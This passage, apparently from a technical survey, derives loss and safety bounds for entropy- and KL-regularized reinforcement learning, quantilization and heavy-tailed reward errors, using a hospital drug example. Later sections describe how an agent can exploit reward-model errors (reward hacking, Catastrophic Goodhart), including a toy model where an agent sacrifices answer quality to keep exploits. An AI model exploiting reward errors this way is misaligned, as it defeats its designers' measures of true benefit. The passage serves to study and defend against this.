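lost reward = Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/α))

As the gap grows, each mistake loses more reward but mistakes become rarer, so the expected loss peaks at 0.28α, when the gap is about 1.28α. At α = 0.1, the loss is 0.005 for a gap of 0.01, 0.028 for a gap of 0.13 and 0.003 for a gap of 0.5. The general limit, α log 2 or 0.69α, is about two and a half times the peak loss.

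The largest possible loss grows with the number of actions. If one of 1,000 drugs is better than the rest, and the rest are equally good, softmax can lose up to 4.4α. The general limit for 1,000 actions is 6.9α.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

A short argument shows that no formula can change this gradually without losing some reward. Take any rule for choosing between two actions, and suppose that when the values change, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most L times the largest change in value.

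Start with a tie. The rule gives at least one of the two actions a probability of 1/2 or less, so call that action A. Now raise the value of A by t and lower the value of B by t. Neither value has changed by more than t, so the probability of A is now at most 1/2 + Lt, and B still has at least 1/2 − Lt. But B is now worse by 2t, so

lost reward ≥ 2t·(1/2 − Lt) = t − 2Lt²

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is largest at t = 1/(4L). Substituting that value gives

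lost reward ≥ 1/(4L) − 1/(8L) = 1/(8L)

*Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same constant with a geometric argument and leaves the final calculation to the reader. For softmax, L is 1/(2α), so any equally gradual rule must lose at least α/4 in reward for some pair of values. Softmax loses at most 0.28α, about 11% more than this lower bound.

If a designer instead starts by requiring that value errors of ε move at most a share s of the probability, then L = s/ε, and the worst-case loss is at least ε/(8s). For example, a hospital that wants errors of 0.01 to change the drug given to no more than 5% of its patients will lose at least 0.025 for some pair of drugs, even when its estimates are perfect.

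The *piecewise linear softmax*, one of the rules Epasto and colleagues construct, reaches this minimum exactly. For two actions, it gives the better one a probability of 1/2 + LΔ/2, capped at 1. At L = 5, which matches softmax at α = 0.1, it never prescribes a drug that is worse by 0.2 or more. They prove that the rule works for any number of actions and never takes one that is more than a chosen margin below the best.

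The rule lacks the ratio bound that protects against rare disasters. If the gap between two drugs shrinks from 0.21 to 0.19, the probability of choosing the worse one rises from zero to 2.5%, which is an infinite ratio. Epasto and colleagues prove that no rule can both bound these ratios and exclude clearly inferior actions. A rule that excludes them picks only A when A is far ahead and only B when B is far ahead, so a finite change in the values changes some probability by an infinite factor. Among rules that bound the ratios, softmax has the best possible tradeoff, up to a constant factor.

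The unavoidable loss grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of actions. Suppose a doctor picks one of n drugs and one of n dosing schedules, and the values of the two choices add up. Any rule for choosing among the n² combinations implies a rule for drugs and a rule for schedules, and neither can change faster than the combined rule. Each therefore has an unavoidable loss, and Epasto and colleagues use game theory to show that some set of values causes both losses at once. So squaring the number of actions doubles the loss. Squaring four times raises the number of actions from 2 to 65,536 and the loss from 1/(8L) to 2/L. For a rule as gradual as softmax, 2/L equals 4α, and softmax itself can lose about 8α.

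This growth comes from allowing every estimate to be wrong at once. If the errors in all the estimates add up to at most ε, for example because the hospital has misjudged only one drug, the piecewise linear rule can keep both its loss and its sensitivity at levels that don't depend on n, but softmax can't.

### Why the loss can still shrink exponentially

These bounds are all proportional to the temperature α, but for a fixed problem the loss falls much faster than α once α is small enough. In the two-action case, the loss Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/α)) is close to Δ·exp(−Δ/α) when α is well below Δ. Müller and Cayci extend this result to problems with many steps, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and an inferior one across all states.

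Their proof follows the policy as t = 1/α increases. In a single decision, the logarithm of each action's probability changes at the rate Q(a) minus the policy's average value. Once the policy is nearly optimal, this rate is about −Δ for an action that is worse by Δ, so the action's probability shrinks exponentially. With many steps the same equation holds, except that the values depend on the current policy. The linear limit guarantees that they differ from the optimal ones by at most a multiple of 1/t. These differences add up to a multiple of log t, which becomes a power of t in the probability itself. The result is

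lost reward ≤ constant · (1/α)^c · exp(−Δ/α), where c = K/(1−γ)

Müller and Cayci also prove a lower bound with the same exponential but a different power, so the loss can't shrink at a faster exponential rate. If the penalty is instead based on the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, the loss shrinks only in proportion to α.

The power c can be so large that the exponential helps only at very low temperatures. With two actions and γ = 0.99, c can be as large as 69. For a gap of 1, the factor (1/α)^69 then outweighs the exponential until α falls below about 0.0024. At higher temperatures, the linear limit is more useful.

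An exponentially small loss may seem to contradict the unavoidable one. The difference is that the exponential result fixes the gap and then lowers α, while the unavoidable loss is the worst case over all gaps:

| Temperature α | Loss when the gap is 0.1 | Worst loss over all gaps | Gap where the worst loss occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
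| 0.02 | 0.0007 | 0.0056 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 0.000005 | 0.0028 | 0.013 |

Softmax loses the most reward when the gap between two actions' values is close to α, so as α falls, the worst case moves to pairs of actions with closer values. The loss is exponentially small only where the gap is many times larger than α. A greedy policy would also be stable there, as long as the value errors stayed below half the gap.

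### Many bad actions

The average loss is a poor guide to safety, because a small chance of a terrible action barely changes it. The chance of taking a bad action also grows with the number of bad actions. Suppose one action is best and 50,000 others are all worse by Δ. With a uniform reference, the odds of taking a bad action are 50,000·exp(−Δ/α) to 1. To keep the total probability of bad actions to one in a million, Δ must be at least α·log(5×10¹⁰), or about 25α. With only one bad action, 14α would be enough.

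If values range from 0 to 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so α has to be about 0.04 or lower. Even with the largest possible gap, raising α to 0.05 increases the probability of a bad action to one in 10,000, and at α = 0.1 that probability is 69%.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRE* that a language model may choose each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000, of which only a few make sense at any given point. If the model gives invalid tokens a total probability of q at each step, an answer of T tokens contains none of them with probability (1−q)^T. For q = 0.001, that is 60% at 512 tokens and 1.7% at 4,096. Huang and colleagues argue that a single error in a chain of reasoning often ruins the answer, though an invalid token doesn't always do so.

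Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives an upper bound on the reward lost over whole answers. Apart from a term for imperfect training, the bound is α times the logarithm of the ratio of possible answers to best ones. For 1,000-token answers, a vocabulary of 150,000 and one best answer, it is about 11,900α. Having a billion equally good answers would lower it by only 21α. If the total reward is at most 1, the bound is informative only if α is below 0.00008. In a simulated problem with 100,000 actions, Shen found that an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were.

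Huang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on competition mathematics with various limits on answer length. Small entropy bonuses improved accuracy when answers could have at most 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried reduced accuracy at limits of 4,096 or more. This fits the explanation, although accuracy alone doesn't show where the probability went. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines the probabilities directly. After training with an ordinary entropy bonus, a model's distribution over the first token of its answer was nearly uniform, and many meaningless tokens now ranked among the most probable.

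Huang et al. and Shen propose similar remedies that rescale the probabilities of the most likely tokens to sum to one and reward entropy only among those tokens. Making other tokens more likely therefore doesn't increase the bonus. The continuity proofs don't cover this bonus, because a slight change in probability can move a token into or out of the group of most likely tokens.

A KL penalty with a better reference policy also helps. The gap required then depends on the total probability that the reference gives to bad actions, however many there are. If that total is 1% and the other actions are equally good, a gap of 9.2α is enough to reduce the learned policy's probability of choosing a bad action to one in a million.

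### Lowering the temperature over time

Since the loss shrinks with α, an agent could start at a high temperature and lower it as it learns. But the continuity bound, ε/(2α), weakens as α falls, and once α reaches ε/2 it no longer limits how much the policy can change. In the limit of zero temperature, the policy can jump again, and the slightest error in favor of one of two tied drugs makes the agent give that drug to everyone.

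The policy can stay equally stable as α falls if the value errors shrink at the same rate. Suppose the hospital's value error after N patients is 1/√N, and it always sets α to ten times this error. Value errors then never change a drug's probability by more than 5 percentage points. After 10,000 patients, α is 0.1 and the worst loss for two drugs is 0.028. After a million, α is 0.01 and the worst loss is 0.0028. But more data won't correct a reward that omits a side effect. That error stays the same size, so lowering α makes the policy more sensitive to it.

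Lowering α can also slow training. Müller and Cayci analyze *natural policy gradient*, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated advantage. They assume that the agent knows its values exactly. After k updates of size η, the distance to the regularized optimum shrinks roughly like exp(−αηk/2), while the optimum itself loses roughly exp(−Δ/α) in reward. The best α is √(2Δ/(ηk)), which gives a total loss of roughly exp(−√(Δηk/2)). With Δ = 0.5 and ηk = 1,000, α is 0.032 and the exponent is about −16. Without regularization the exponent is −500, so in this idealized setting regularization eventually makes training slower.

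Smoothness can reduce the number of simulator calls that planning needs, but the reduction also depends on α. In *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2019) estimate a state's value by calling a simulator. For a fixed α, the number of calls needed for accuracy δ grows roughly like 1/δ⁴, compared with (1/δ)^log(1/δ) for a standard method without regularization. But the estimate includes the entropy bonus, which can add as much as α log n/(1−γ) to the value. If α is low enough to keep this maximum addition within δ, the faster part of the algorithm never runs, because it requires δ to be below (1−√γ)α/n.

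Many agents adjust α automatically, commonly by setting a target for the policy's entropy, then raising α when the entropy is below the target and lowering it when the entropy is above the target. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) explains that a sensible target depends on the set of actions. For continuous actions, where entropy can be negative, a common default is minus the number of dimensions. If the action is a single number between −0.005 and 0.005, the default target is −1, but the highest possible entropy, that of the uniform policy, is log 0.01, or about −4.6 nats. The agent can never reach the target, so α keeps rising. The paper proposes placing the target between the entropy of the uniform policy and that of the least random policy that is still reasonable.

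An entropy target can also reintroduce the jump. Suppose the hospital adjusts α so that its policy always has the entropy of a 90/10 split. With two drugs and a uniform reference, entropy depends only on Δ/α, so α must equal Δ/log 9. As the gap Δ closes, α shrinks with it, and the favored drug's probability stays at 90% until the ranking reverses, when it drops to 10% at once. Sharing one slowly changing α across many states makes the jump much less severe, because a tie in one state hardly affects α.

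A minimum temperature prevents the policy from jumping. Shen's method adjusts the temperature (the entropy coefficient) during training but keeps it between fixed limits. With an ordinary entropy bonus and a lower limit of 0.05, value errors of 0.01 could shift at most 10 percentage points of probability between actions in a single decision.

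## Proofs of what staying near a trusted reference guarantees

A policy can change gradually and still be dangerous, for example because the reward leaves out a fatal side effect. A trusted reference policy offers another kind of protection, since an agent that stays near it can't do much more harm than the reference does. How much more depends on how one measures nearness. For now, assume the reference is safe. Suppose the hospital's doctors give a usually fatal drug combination to only one patient in a million, but the reward function mistakenly favors it.

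### The KL penalty with bounded rewards

The regularized policy is opt(a) = ref(a)·exp(r(a)/α)/Z, where r(a) is the estimated reward and Z is the average of exp(r/α) under the reference. Suppose that the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R. Z is an average, so it can't be smaller than its smallest term, exp(r_min/α). The numerator is at most ref(a)·exp(r_max/α), which gives

opt(a) ≤ ref(a)·exp(R/α)

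An event with probability p under the reference has probability at most p·exp(R/α) under the regularized policy. This follows from adding up the bound on each action in the event.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is 148 at α = 0.2, so the agent gives the fatal combination to at most 0.015% of patients. At α = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and the limit is 2.2%. At α = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, so the limit guarantees nothing. At that α, the agent can choose the fatal combination 99.8% of the time if that combination has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0.

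The bound is tighter if the reference has a high average reward. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so α log Z is at least the reference's average reward. The factor for an action is therefore at most exp((r(a) − reference average)/α). If the doctors' treatments average 0.6, no action's reward can exceed that average by more than 0.4. At α = 0.05, the factor is at most exp(8), about 3,000, so at most 0.3% of patients receive the fatal combination.

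When a language model gets one score for a finished answer, R is the range of that score, however long the answer is. If the model instead gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of 100 sentences and the scores are added, R is 100, and α has to be 100 times as high as for a single score between 0 and 1 to give the same guarantee.

### A cap on the KL divergence

A designer can also cap the KL divergence and let the agent maximize reward under the cap. The solution is again a tilted reference, but its temperature α depends on the rewards, so p·exp(R/α) is no longer a fixed limit.

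To find the limit, suppose that a policy raises the probability of an event from p to x. The smallest KL divergence that allows this comes from multiplying all the probabilities inside the event by x/p and all the others by (1−x)/(1−p). Any unevenness within either group would only add to the divergence. So every such policy satisfies

KL(π‖ref) ≥ x·log(x/p) + (1−x)·log((1−x)/(1−p))

Setting the right-hand side equal to the cap and solving for x gives the highest probability that the cap allows:

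| Cap on total KL divergence | Event with p = 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 39% |
| 20 nats | 100% | 100% | 74% |

With a cap of 1 nat, the agent can give the fatal combination to up to 9.5% of patients. Making the combination a million times rarer under the reference only about halves this limit, because the limit depends on the logarithm of p, the combination's probability under the reference. At the original p, keeping the agent's probability below one in 1,000 would require a cap of about 0.006 nats.

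The table refers to the total divergence over everything the agent does. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues likewise advise language model developers to think in terms of total divergence instead of divergence per token. An average of 0.02 nats per token may look small, but it adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. Most of that could come from a few early tokens that commit the model to an unusual answer, after which the remaining tokens add little divergence.

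A stricter cap limits the largest value of log(π(a)/ref(a)) over all actions, instead of the average. If that maximum is k, no action becomes more than exp(k) times as likely, so the event's probability is at most p·exp(k). At k = 1, at most 2.7 patients in a million receive the fatal combination. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) uses this measure to limit copying. Its reference is a model trained without a given copyrighted work, and such a model would usually be extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage of that work by chance.

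*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this condition and still enable verbatim copying. The bound is relative to what the reference would do with the same prompt, and if the prompt already contains most of a passage, even the reference may complete it. The bound also applies to one response at a time, and over several responses the factors multiply.

### Why total variation gives weaker protection

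If a designer caps the total variation distance from the reference at 0.095, the agent can add up to 9.5 percentage points to the probability of any event, including one that has zero probability under the reference. A finite KL divergence from the reference would keep that event's probability at zero.

The KL cap also leaves more room for useful changes than the total variation cap. With a KL cap of 1 nat, an agent that chooses evenly between two ordinary drugs can switch to always choosing one, which takes only 0.69 nats. The total variation cap of 0.095 would limit the preferred drug to 59.5%, even though both caps let the fatal combination reach 9.5% of patients.

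Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation cap, only the actions with the highest possible expected reward become more likely. Moving a percentage point of probability uses the same amount of the cap wherever it goes, so the agent moves it from the worst actions to the best ones. If the reward is faulty, the highest-scoring action may be one that exploits the fault. A KL penalty instead spreads the increase over many good actions, because concentrating it on a rare one incurs a larger penalty.

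The direction of the KL divergence matters too. Suppose an agent follows the doctors 95% of the time and otherwise takes a disastrous action that they never take. KL(π‖ref) is infinite, but KL(ref‖π) is only about 0.05 nats. The reversed divergence averages over the reference's actions, so the disastrous action affects it only by making the agent slightly less likely to do what the doctors do.

### The penalty as insurance against overestimated rewards

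The KL penalty also gives a guarantee about the agent's true reward. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the estimated reward of action a is too high, so that the true reward is r(a) − Δ(a). A negative Δ means that the estimate is too low. Let M be the average of exp(Δ/α) under the reference, and tilt the reference by the overestimates:

tilt(a) = ref(a)·exp(Δ(a)/α)/M

Writing out the KL divergence of any policy π from this distribution gives

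KL(π‖tilt) = KL(π‖ref) − Σ π(a)Δ(a)/α + log M

The left-hand side is never negative, so

Σ π(a)Δ(a) ≤ α·KL(π‖ref) + α log M

The sum on the left is how much the estimates exaggerate the policy's expected reward. If M is at most 1, log M is zero or negative, so the exaggeration can't exceed the KL penalty. The policy's true expected reward is then at least its estimated reward minus the penalty, which is the quantity the regularized agent maximizes. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derive this condition on M and show that it describes all the errors the penalty protects against.

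Suppose the doctors prescribe drug A to 90% of patients and B to 10%. The hospital now estimates that A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.8. At α = 0.1, the regularized agent prescribes B to 69% of patients:

| Policy | Estimated reward | KL penalty | Guaranteed true reward if M ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.530 | 0 | 0.530 |
| Regularized | 0.707 | 0.100 | 0.607 |
| Always B | 0.800 | 0.230 | 0.570 |

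The regularized policy has the best guarantee, because maximizing the regularized objective and maximizing the guarantee are the same problem.

The condition on M requires the average overestimate under the reference to be zero or less, so if the estimate for one action is too high, others must be too low. If some estimates are too high and none are too low, M exceeds 1 and the guarantee falls by α log M. This loss is often small. At α = 0.1, overestimating the value of an action that has probability p = 10⁻⁶ under the reference by 1 lowers the guarantee by only 0.002, but overestimating it by 2 lowers the guarantee by 0.62. The penalty offsets about the first α log(1/p) of the overestimate, which is 1.4 here, and almost nothing beyond that. If very large overestimates are common enough, M is infinite and there is no guarantee, as the next section discusses.

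The agent can also meet its guarantee and still do worse than the doctors. Suppose A is really worth 0.8 and B 0.6. These errors satisfy the condition, and the agent earns 0.66, which is above its guarantee of 0.607. The doctors earn 0.78 because they mostly prescribe A.

### The imaginary adversary

Several papers describe the same result as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and then an imaginary adversary lowers the rewards. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to this game when the adversary incurs an exponential penalty for each reduction.

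Under the condition M ≤ 1, the adversary does the most damage to a given policy by choosing Δ(a) = α·log(π(a)/ref(a)). This lowers the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference and raises the reward of the others. In the example, the adversary lowers B's reward from 0.8 to 0.607 and raises A's from 0.5 to 0.607. The two drugs are then equally good, so the agent can't gain by changing its policy. Ortega and Lee prove that the adversary's best strategy always makes the agent indifferent, as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

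Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the idea to problems with many steps and a wide class of regularizers. They prove that the best regularized policy is also optimal for the adversary's worst-case reward without regularization. For a KL penalty this is weaker than it sounds, because the worst-case reward makes all the available actions equally good, so always prescribing B would also be optimal. The regularized policy's advantage is that it has the best guarantee before the adversary chooses the reward.

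For entropy regularization, Husain and colleagues calculate the adversary's penalty in each state as α times the equally weighted average of exp(Δ/α) − 1 over actions, where Δ is the amount by which the adversary lowers an action's reward. With two drugs and α = 0.1, lowering one drug's reward by 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.086, while lowering it by 0.5 incurs one of 7.4. The penalty therefore favors small changes, and entropy regularization protects against small reward errors.

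Brekelmans and colleagues show what the adversary does in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 whenever it steps in water. In the square next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving toward the water. Stronger regularization protects against larger reductions in reward, but it also lowers the value the agent can guarantee.

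They also explain a puzzling earlier result by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine, which suggested that more entropy regularization could make an agent less robust. For n actions, the entropy objective is α log n higher than the equivalent KL objective with a uniform reference. A policy is guaranteed to reach this higher value only if the true rewards exceed the estimates by enough to make up the difference, which grows with α. Subtracting the constant α log n removes the apparent loss of robustness without changing the agent's behavior.

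The adversary is an interpretation of the mathematics, and real reward errors may differ from the ones it would choose. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing reward hacking, argues that distance from the initial policy isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is. Giving a harmless treatment to 10% of patients instead of 0.1% adds exactly as much KL divergence as making the same change with a lethal one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting it.

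*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes an adversary that does target uncertain rewards. Here the designer has a probability distribution over the true reward of each answer, and the adversary can shift that distribution toward low rewards at a KL cost. The result is a corrected reward for each answer:

corrected reward = −β·log(average of exp(−r/β))

The constant β sets how pessimistic the correction is, and it need not equal the temperature of the policy's own KL penalty. Suppose one answer is certain to have a reward of 0.5, and another is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or 1. At β = 0.1, the correction leaves the first answer's reward at 0.5 but lowers the second's from an average of 0.5 to 0.07. An ordinary KL penalty would treat the two answers alike if the reference gave them the same probability.

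### Quantilization

Quantilization directly limits the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the reference's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The agent ranks the reference's actions by estimated value, keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 0.1 and 100 treatments that the doctors use equally often, the agent picks at random among the ten with the highest estimates.

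Every action that the agent keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other action drops to zero. (An action on the boundary may be kept in part.) So for any hidden cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ ref(a)c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the doctors' expected hidden cost, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is, and however large the estimated rewards are. At q = 0.1, at most one patient in 100,000 receives the fatal combination.

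This is much stronger than a KL cap of the same size. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the reference. Other policies with that divergence could give the fatal combination to 20% of patients.

No policy with the same guarantee has a higher estimated value than a quantilizer. One possible hidden cost is 1/ref(a) on a single action a and zero on all others. Its average is 1 under the reference and π(a)/ref(a) under a policy π. A policy that keeps the average of every possible hidden cost within 1/q times its average under the reference must therefore keep π(a) at or below ref(a)/q for each action. A quantilizer maximizes estimated value under that limit by giving the actions with the highest estimated values as much probability as the limit allows.

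The agent can get the same factor simply by drawing ten treatments from the doctors' distribution and using the one with the highest estimate. It can choose a given treatment only if at least one of the ten draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most ten times the doctors' probability of choosing it.

Quantilization also has a worst-case guarantee. If the rewards overstate the true value by an average of at most k under the reference, and never understate it, the agent's true reward is at least its estimated reward minus k/q. This bound depends only on the ordinary average of the error, while the KL guarantee depends on the average of exp(Δ/α), so a single huge overestimate can make the KL guarantee useless.

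The designer still has to believe that k is small. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget some possible failures when writing a reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for a side effect that the doctors see every week, but less so if ordinary actions often have very good or very bad hidden effects, a case where MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly. Equally large hidden benefits might balance the doctors' hidden harms, and a quantilizer could multiply the harms by ten without keeping the benefits. *MONA* adds that a suitable q and reference distribution are hard to choose.

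### Quantilization over many steps

Repeated decisions cause another problem. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but fatal together, and doctors prescribe each to 10% of patients independently, so that 1% get both. An agent with q = 0.1 that decides on each drug separately might prescribe both to everybody. Each drug would become ten times as common, but the fatal combination would become 100 times as common. Over six such decisions, a sequence of choices can become a million times as likely.

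If the agent applied quantilization to whole treatment plans instead, the combination could reach at most 10% of patients. But the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length, and chance events during treatment make the plans hard to rank.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, extended quantilization to Markov decision processes by assuming that the hidden penalty depends on the state. The designer assumes that the penalty averages at most 1 across states, weighted by the discounted time the reference policy spends in each. A constant η converts the penalty into units of reward, and the agent maximizes its reward under the worst penalty that fits the designer's assumption.

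The worst penalty puts everything on the state where the agent's share of time is the largest multiple of the reference's share. The agent's objective is therefore

average reward − η·(largest ratio of agent's time to reference's time in any state)

With η = 0.02, a policy that spends up to five times as long in a state as the doctors do has a penalty of 0.1. If the agent enters a state that the reference never visits, the ratio of its time there to the reference's is infinite. Sampling from the top fraction of actions is no longer the solution, because the agent has to pass through some states to reach others and so can't freely choose how long it spends in each.

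*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows how to find the best policy with a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The unknowns are the shares of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. One set of constraints makes these shares consistent with how states follow one another. Another requires that, for every state, the objective be at most the average reward minus η times that state's time ratio. The program maximizes the objective, and dividing each action's share by the total for its state gives the policy.

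This approach handles the two drugs only if the state records what the patient has already taken. Then "the patient has taken both drugs" is a separate state, and the agent is penalized for reaching it more often than the doctors do. If the state omits that history, the agent can still produce the combination without being penalized for it.

Kosoy had earlier proved that the optimal value of this objective varies continuously with the rewards, the transition probabilities, the discount factor, η and the reference's time in each state. As with ordinary optimal values, this continuity doesn't prevent the policy from jumping when two very different policies are almost equally good.

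### Gradual change and bounded ratios

A quantilizer making a single decision can also change its policy abruptly when its value estimates change slightly. Suppose the doctors use 100 treatments equally often, the agent estimates ten of them at 0.501 and the other 90 at 0.500, and q = 0.1. The agent samples from the ten with the higher estimates. If those ten estimates fall by 0.001 and ten others rise by 0.001, the agent samples only from the new ten, so the total variation distance between the old and new policies is 1, the largest possible.

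A softmax policy at α = 0.1 would move only 0.1 percentage points of probability in this example. But the quantilizer never prescribes a treatment more than ten times as often as the doctors do, before or after the jump. Softmax has no such limit unless the rewards are bounded. If an error gives a treatment that doctors choose one time in a million an estimate of 3, while all the others stay near 0.5, softmax prescribes it to almost every patient, even though its policy would have changed gradually as that estimate rose.

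Continuity concerns how much the agent's policy changes when its estimates change slightly, while a ratio bound concerns how much the policy differs from the reference. A hospital needs continuity if it is worried about running out of a drug overnight, and the ratio bound if it is worried about harms that the reward leaves out.

One way to get both is to cut off the estimates at a fixed minimum and maximum before applying softmax. This never increases the difference between two sets of estimates, so the continuity bound still holds, and R is now fixed. But the resulting policy can earn much less than a quantilizer. To guarantee a factor of ten for rewards between 0 and 1, exp(1/α) has to be at most 10, so α must be at least about 0.43. Suppose 10% of the doctors' treatments are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 earns 1, while softmax at α = 0.43 earns 0.53.

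A better way is to keep the KL penalty and add the quantilizer's limit as a constraint, so that π(a) can't exceed ref(a)/q. The solution is

π(a) = ref(a)·min(1/q, exp((Q(a) − μ)/α))

where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio bound holds by construction, and the policy changes just as gradually as ordinary softmax.

The proof compares the best policies π and π′ for two sets of values, Q and Q′, that differ by at most ε. The constraint allows any mixture of two permitted policies, so each best policy beats the other, on its own values, by at least α times the KL divergence of the other from it. Adding the two inequalities gives

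Σ (π(a) − π′(a))·(Q(a) − Q′(a)) ≥ α·[KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π)]

Let d be the total variation distance between the policies. The left-hand side is at most 2dε. By Pinsker's inequality, each KL divergence is at least 2d², so the right-hand side is at least 4αd². Therefore d ≤ ε/(2α), the same bound as for softmax without the constraint.

With q = 0.1 and α = 0.1, this policy earns more than 0.999 in the example where the quantilizer earned 1. In general, its estimated reward falls below the quantilizer's by at most α·log(1/q), which is 0.23 at these settings. This follows from the same comparison that gave the upper limit on softmax's loss.

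## When large reward errors defeat the KL penalty

The KL penalty's guarantee on true reward fails if the average of exp(Δ/α) under the reference policy is infinite, where Δ is the amount by which the estimated reward is too high and α is the weight on the penalty. Whether the average is finite depends on how quickly overestimates become rarer as they get larger.

### Light and heavy tails

Suppose the hospital scores whole treatment plans with a learned reward model. If a plan drawn from the doctors' usual practice scores above t with probability exp(−t), about one plan in 500 million scores above 20. If that probability is 1/t², one plan in 400 does.

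A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this probability shrinks more slowly than exp(−ct) for every positive c. Power laws such as 1/t² are heavy-tailed. The normal distribution is *light-tailed*, and so is any distribution whose values have a maximum.

When rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the average of exp(reward/α) is infinite at every temperature α. This average is the Z in the regularized policy's formula, so the formula no longer defines a policy. No best regularized policy exists, because the agent can raise its reward minus the KL penalty without limit. The continuity bounds compare best policies, so they don't apply here.

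### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as small as you like. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

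The proof takes the rare plans that score above a threshold and makes them slightly less rare. Suppose a plan scores above t with probability 1/t², for every t of at least 1. The average score is then 2, and one plan in a trillion scores above a million. Now multiply the probabilities of all those plans by the same factor, so that together they make up 10 in a million, and scale everything else down to compensate. Since each of these plans scores more than a million, they add at least 10 to the average. (They actually add 20, because scores above a million average two million.) The KL divergence is

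0.00001·log(0.00001/10⁻¹²) + 0.99999·log(0.99999/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.00015 nats

Raising the threshold makes the same gain even cheaper:

| Threshold | Probability under the reference | New probability | KL divergence | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats | 20 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 20 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 nats | 20 |

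Larger gains are just as easy. If one plan in a million scores above a billion, the average rises by 2,000 for 0.00003 nats.

The divergence is roughly the plans' new probability, 10/t, times the logarithm of one over their original probability. If the tail is exp(−t), that logarithm is t, so the divergence stays close to 10 nats however high the threshold t is. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

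The agent's proxy reward rises by 20, but its patients are about as well off as before. If the true utility is light-tailed under the reference policy, a small KL divergence can change its average only slightly. For a normally distributed utility with a standard deviation of 1, the average changes by at most √(2·KL), which is 0.017 at 0.00015 nats.

The same construction works for language models when the reward depends only on the finished text. It multiplies the probability of every high-scoring answer by the same factor, then computes the token probabilities that produce this distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has the required reward and divergence.

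"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the theorem's result, which is that true utility fails to improve. True utility falls only if the newly common plans are extremely harmful. That can happen if harms are heavy-tailed too. For example, a harm of a million units to one patient in 100,000 lowers the average by 10.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such a policy. An agent that learns by sampling from the reference would need about a trillion samples to find one plan that scores above a million, unless it can get there gradually through lower-scoring plans. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case true utility might grow too.

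They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target. In their toy model, an agent can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how large the exploited error is. Once the exploits bring in most of the reward, the agent loses far more reward by halving their frequency than by letting quality fall back to the reference policy's level. It therefore gives up quality to stay within its KL limit.

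### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for a proxy reward V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If V and X are light-tailed and independent under the reference policy, and V has no upper limit, then the regularized agent's average true utility grows without limit as α approaches zero.

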